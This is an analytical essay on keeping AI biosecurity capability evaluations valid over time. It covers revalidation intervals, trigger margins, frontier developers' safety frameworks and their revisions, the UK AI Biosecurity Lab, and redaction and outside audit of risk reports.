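How often to review evidence depends on how fast it ages and how much harm a mistake would do. In an earlier example, a poor score lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 20% to 0.8%. Suppose that each month there is a 4% chance that something makes this evidence invalid without anyone noticing, and that the chance of danger then goes back to 20%. After *m* months, the overall chance of danger is

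0.96ᵐ × 0.8% + (1 − 0.96ᵐ) × 20%.

This reaches 5% after about six months and 8.2% after a year. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, safeguards are worth having once the chance passes 5%, so the developer should renew the evidence within six months. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the limit is 1% and the evidence lasts about eight days. No one could review a test that often, so a developer who accepts the higher ratio should keep the safeguards on regardless of the test result. The 4% is a guess, but the calculation shows that two developers with the same evidence could reasonably choose very different intervals.

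Very short intervals between evaluations can make the evidence worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late and some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. A developer can reduce this conflict by checking the triggers every month, which takes little time, and doing a full validation less often.

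A trigger has to fire early enough to leave time to respond. If scores rise by *g* points a month and a replacement test takes *t* months to build, the trigger should be at least *g* × *t* points below the limit. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by roughly 2.25 points a month in early 2025 and 0.67 a month over the following year. If a replacement takes six months to build, the margin should be 13.5 points at the faster rate and 4 at the slower one. The register's 14-point margin for the question benchmark uses the faster rate, which is the safer choice.

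Safeguards may need much more lead time than tests. RAND (2026) identified nine measures that could together reduce the risk of an AI-enabled biological attack, and cautioned that some would take years to build, test and put in place. A developer that waits for its own evaluations to show danger would start on the slower ones too late.

Triggers also fire by chance. If a register has 12 independent triggers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The owner's first step should therefore be quick, such as rerunning the test. Otherwise staff may ignore the register, or set the triggers so high that they hardly ever fire.

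### What to do when evidence lapses

The default should treat reassuring and worrying evidence differently, because a failure to find uplift goes out of date much faster than a finding of uplift. After its expiry date, a reassuring result should no longer be used to rule out uplift, but expiry should not cancel precautions based on an old finding of danger.

Anthropic followed a similar principle with Claude Opus 4, applying stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI did much the same in cybersecurity in 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused any work with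 Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and had taken the same approach in 2025 when its models began to show advanced biological abilities. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the critical threshold.

That precaution lasted 25 days, until more testing settled the question. A similar precaution for biology would probably have to last much longer. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, while detecting one in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

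A developer therefore needs a default that it can keep in place for months. Withdrawing a model completely would be hard to sustain for that long and would put managers under pressure to declare old evidence valid. Limiting the most hazardous kinds of help to vetted users is easier to maintain.

### The rules in force

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have their own rules for when to test models and when to change the tests. All three have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act.

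In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its rules as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which introduced Risk Reports that give the company's overall assessment of the danger from its models. Anthropic had revised the policy four times by July, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), which covers biological and chemical capabilities as one of three areas the company tracks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 2024, and the company has revised it since.

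| Rules | Validity of tests | Frequency | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No specific standard, but Risk Reports must give the evidence and reasoning | A Risk Report every 3–6 months, and an extra analysis for a significantly more capable public release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them |
| OpenAI, version 2 | In-depth studies check what automated tests appear to show | Before major releases and after significant changes to a model or its use | A review at least once a year, with advice from an internal safety group |
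| Google DeepMind, February 2025 version | Tests should give models suitable tools and leave a safety margin | "Regularly", with no fixed interval | The company publishes substantive changes when it considers them appropriate |
| EU Code | Tests must have internal and external validity and be reproducible | An updated report at least every 6 months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | An assessment of the developer's framework at least every 12 months, and a log of changes with reasons |

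The EU Code deals most directly with tests that go out of date. Developers must update their report on a model if new developments seriously undermine the "external validity" of its evaluations, the Code's term for how well test results indicate the model's behavior outside the test. They must also describe in advance the conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Changes that can require an update include access to new tools and more computing time, so the Code covers models that become more capable without further training.

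Even so, the Code sets no minimum level of agreement between a test and laboratory results. A developer could claim external validity for a question set by writing a plausible argument. Outsiders would have trouble checking the claim, because the full reports go to the EU's AI Office and the public sees at most a summary.

Anthropic is more specific about dates than about validity. A Risk Report describes the company's models as they were on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes out six months later, the information in the current one can be seven months old by then. For biological risks, the company promises an extra analysis between reports only when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This rule does not require a new analysis if someone publishes a powerful new protein-design tool that an existing Claude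 model can operate.

The policy does not name the tests that determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped such lists in 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Leaving the tests unnamed makes it easier to retire a saturated benchmark, but outsiders can't tell before a release which results would count against the model.

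The policy does name an owner, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees and interprets the policy and approves decisions about models. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the thresholds, so the board's approval is the main check on them. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

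Version 2 of OpenAI's framework comes closest to building validation into testing. Automated tests can cover many models, and slower studies, which can include laboratory work, then check whether a high score means that a model has crossed a threshold. But the framework ties testing to releases and significant changes, so a result for an unchanged model has no expiry date.

These rules may soon change. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was looking to develop the framework further. In May, OpenAI had also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. That document has sections on risk tiers for biological and other weapons, input from outside experts, and how OpenAI approves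 and assesses changes to the document.

Google DeepMind moved away from fixed intervals. In 2024 it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The February 2025 version of its policy requires only regular testing, but the company can test more often, or lower the score that raises an alert, if models improve faster than expected. That is a sensible trigger, but without a fixed schedule, outsiders can't tell whether a review is overdue.

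### Watching for changes outside the company

Many of the developments that make a test obsolete happen in other laboratories, so evaluators need a systematic way to notice them. Researchers on biological risk have designed several methods.

Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, asked experts to judge how mature eight life-science technologies were and would become in the near future. They also estimated how each technology could lower the barriers facing a group without a state's resources. Because the method is explicit, analysts can repeat the questions later and see which answers have changed. Del Castello and Willis recommend consulting a wider variety of experts in future.

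Adding new experts makes it harder to see change over time. Suppose ten experts give a technology an average rating of 2.8 on a five-point scale, and ten different experts give it an average of 3.3 two years later. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45, so the 0.5 rise could easily be due to chance. If the same ten people answer both times and their two ratings correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to about 0.24 and the rise is much more convincing. Analysts should therefore keep some of the original experts when they add new ones, just as evaluators keep some old questions when they link two tests.

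In 2018, a US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine committee on synthetic biology listed the bottlenecks that limited each capability of concern, along with developments to monitor because they could remove those bottlenecks. An evaluator can make each bottleneck and its related developments a register entry. If a safety claim depends on a bottleneck, news that someone has removed it should trigger a review.

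A second committee, which reported on AI in the life sciences in 2025, recommended an "if-then" approach. If researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, governments should watch for models with the ability the data could support. If such a model appears, governments should watch what people produce with it. Data can give an earlier warning than test scores because it has to be collected before anyone can train a model on it.

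Published experiments can also trigger a re-assessment. Hindustan Times reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. This result would be a good reason to review any claim that biological AI models can only predict or design single proteins, although the viruses are not human pathogens and the experiment provides little evidence about what a novice could do.

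Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole workflow, from planning experiments to laboratory automation. A suitable trigger for the agent task in the register would be a publicly available agent completing a harmless workflow of this kind. A test of one tool at a time would then need an early review.

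These methods are useful because they make someone re-examine a claim that might otherwise stay in use, but none of them can show how much a development changes the risk. They can also miss a development that might help an attacker if no committee thought to list it.

### What the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will evaluate

In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. Its published plans so far do not include testing AI models, though its name suggests that it might. According to the government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will initially aim to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will use advanced AI for this work, and its research will also address risks that AI makes worse.

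Hindustan Times describes a second objective, ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. That could include evaluating models, but the government does not list model evaluation among the lab's initial work. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that further details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge, so its role could still grow.

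The UK AI Security Institute remains responsible for testing models and will get an extra £120 million under the same announcement. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls it the best-funded government agency that focuses on regularly evaluating leading models. Even 5% of the new money would pay for about four trials that each cost as much as the Active Site trial, enough for one every six months for two years. But if METR is right that trained staff are scarcer than money, the institute would first need to find people to run them.

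The lab could still help with validation by comparing scores on harmless computer tasks with results from laboratory experiments, since it will bring together biologists and AI researchers and have access to the latest models. It would be less suitable as an independent judge of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing resources and model credits, alongside £100 million from the government. If the lab evaluated their models, it would need rules to prevent its dependence on their support from influencing its judgements.

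### Better tests or easier thresholds

A developer has to revise its rules or it will end up relying on tests that no longer mean anything, but if it can revise them freely, it can also avoid a threshold by redefining it. The argument over recent policies is largely about how to tell revisions that keep the tests meaningful from revisions that avoid a threshold.

Supporters of revision argue that early rules can get in the way of good safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who led development of Anthropic's 2026 policy, wrote that he was glad to remove some old requirements because he felt they had distorted the company's efforts. The three-month testing interval is a plausible example of such a requirement.

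Critics worry about what developers give up when they rewrite a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them to treat the policy as an explicit commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also says that the goals in its new safety roadmap are not hard commitments.

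OpenAI has faced similar criticism. The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised version 2's clearer structure but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* noted that the framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

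The timing of revisions is also suspicious, since developers often revise thresholds just as their models approach them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds in the original. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons (CB-2) in May 2026 and concluded in June that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. In July, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research, specifying that a model would not cross it if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed.

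This timing is not good evidence of bad faith. Developers learn most about what a threshold should mean when they have to apply it to a real model, so honest revisions will also cluster around the time a threshold starts to matter. Outsiders therefore need some other way to tell honest revisions from self-serving ones.

The most useful check is to apply the old and new rules to the same results and publish both conclusions. If a model is below the threshold under both, the revision did not affect the decision. If it crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers know that the decision depends on the change in wording and can examine why the wording changed. This takes little extra work because the developer already has the results. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos 5, outsiders would not have had to compare the two definitions themselves.

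Developers can also set the procedure for revisions in advance, even if they can't predict the revisions themselves. They could commit to giving notice before any change that makes a threshold harder to reach, and to applying such a change only to models they have not yet tested. Stricter rules could take effect at once. Anthropic records every change in a public log, but it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. That gives outsiders little chance to object before the company uses the new rules.

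With a notice period, the developer might have to keep unnecessary safeguards on for a few more months if a threshold turned out to be badly worded. Changes to test items, graders or elicitation should therefore be exempt from this procedure, so that evaluators can fix errors as soon as they find them. They would still need to record each change and rescore old results where possible.

### Secrecy and outside checks

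Outsiders can check a revision only if they can see enough of the evidence. Some secrecy is hard to avoid with hazardous material, but a developer can also use it to hide a weak test, and readers can't tell from an omission in a report which reason applies.

Anthropic allows itself to redact public Risk Reports for reasons including public safety, privacy, legal obligations and trade secrets. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The reason helps readers tell whether a detail was withheld because it is hazardous or because it is commercially sensitive, though they still have to trust it. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report, so some people who did not write it can object if the public version is misleading.

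As a stronger check, Anthropic has designed an outside review similar to the private auditor access SecureBio proposed. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the redactions are justified. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The company calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for this work.

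Anthropic has to arrange this outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report on a model that has crossed only a biological threshold could therefore redact most of the evidence on biological weapons without requiring outside review, even though biology is one of the subjects where secrecy is most justified and outside checks are most needed. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but that review may be private. A better rule would require outside review whenever a developer withholds evidence that its decision on a biological threshold depends on.

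Much of the information that outsiders need is not hazardous. Developers could publish the number of questions, the share that specialists found faulty, the refusal rate, the conditions for the expert baseline and the date of the last validation. They could also release each model's results on every question, identified only by number, so that outside statisticians could check for saturation and drifting items. An attacker might use the scores to choose a model, but developers already publish many of them.

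An auditor needs private access to check the questions themselves, though not necessarily to the whole test. If an auditor draws 60 questions at random from a 300-question benchmark and finds no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 13 of the 300 are faulty. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a developer could otherwise select its best questions. A sample is less useful for checking whether the test covers the whole construct, so the auditor would also need to see the plan the test's makers wrote it from.

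Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could carry out these audits, since they already test models before release. They would still need to publish results that others can use. Without revealing any questions, a short statement could give the claim they examined, how many questions they checked, the faults they found and whether they agreed with the developer's decision.
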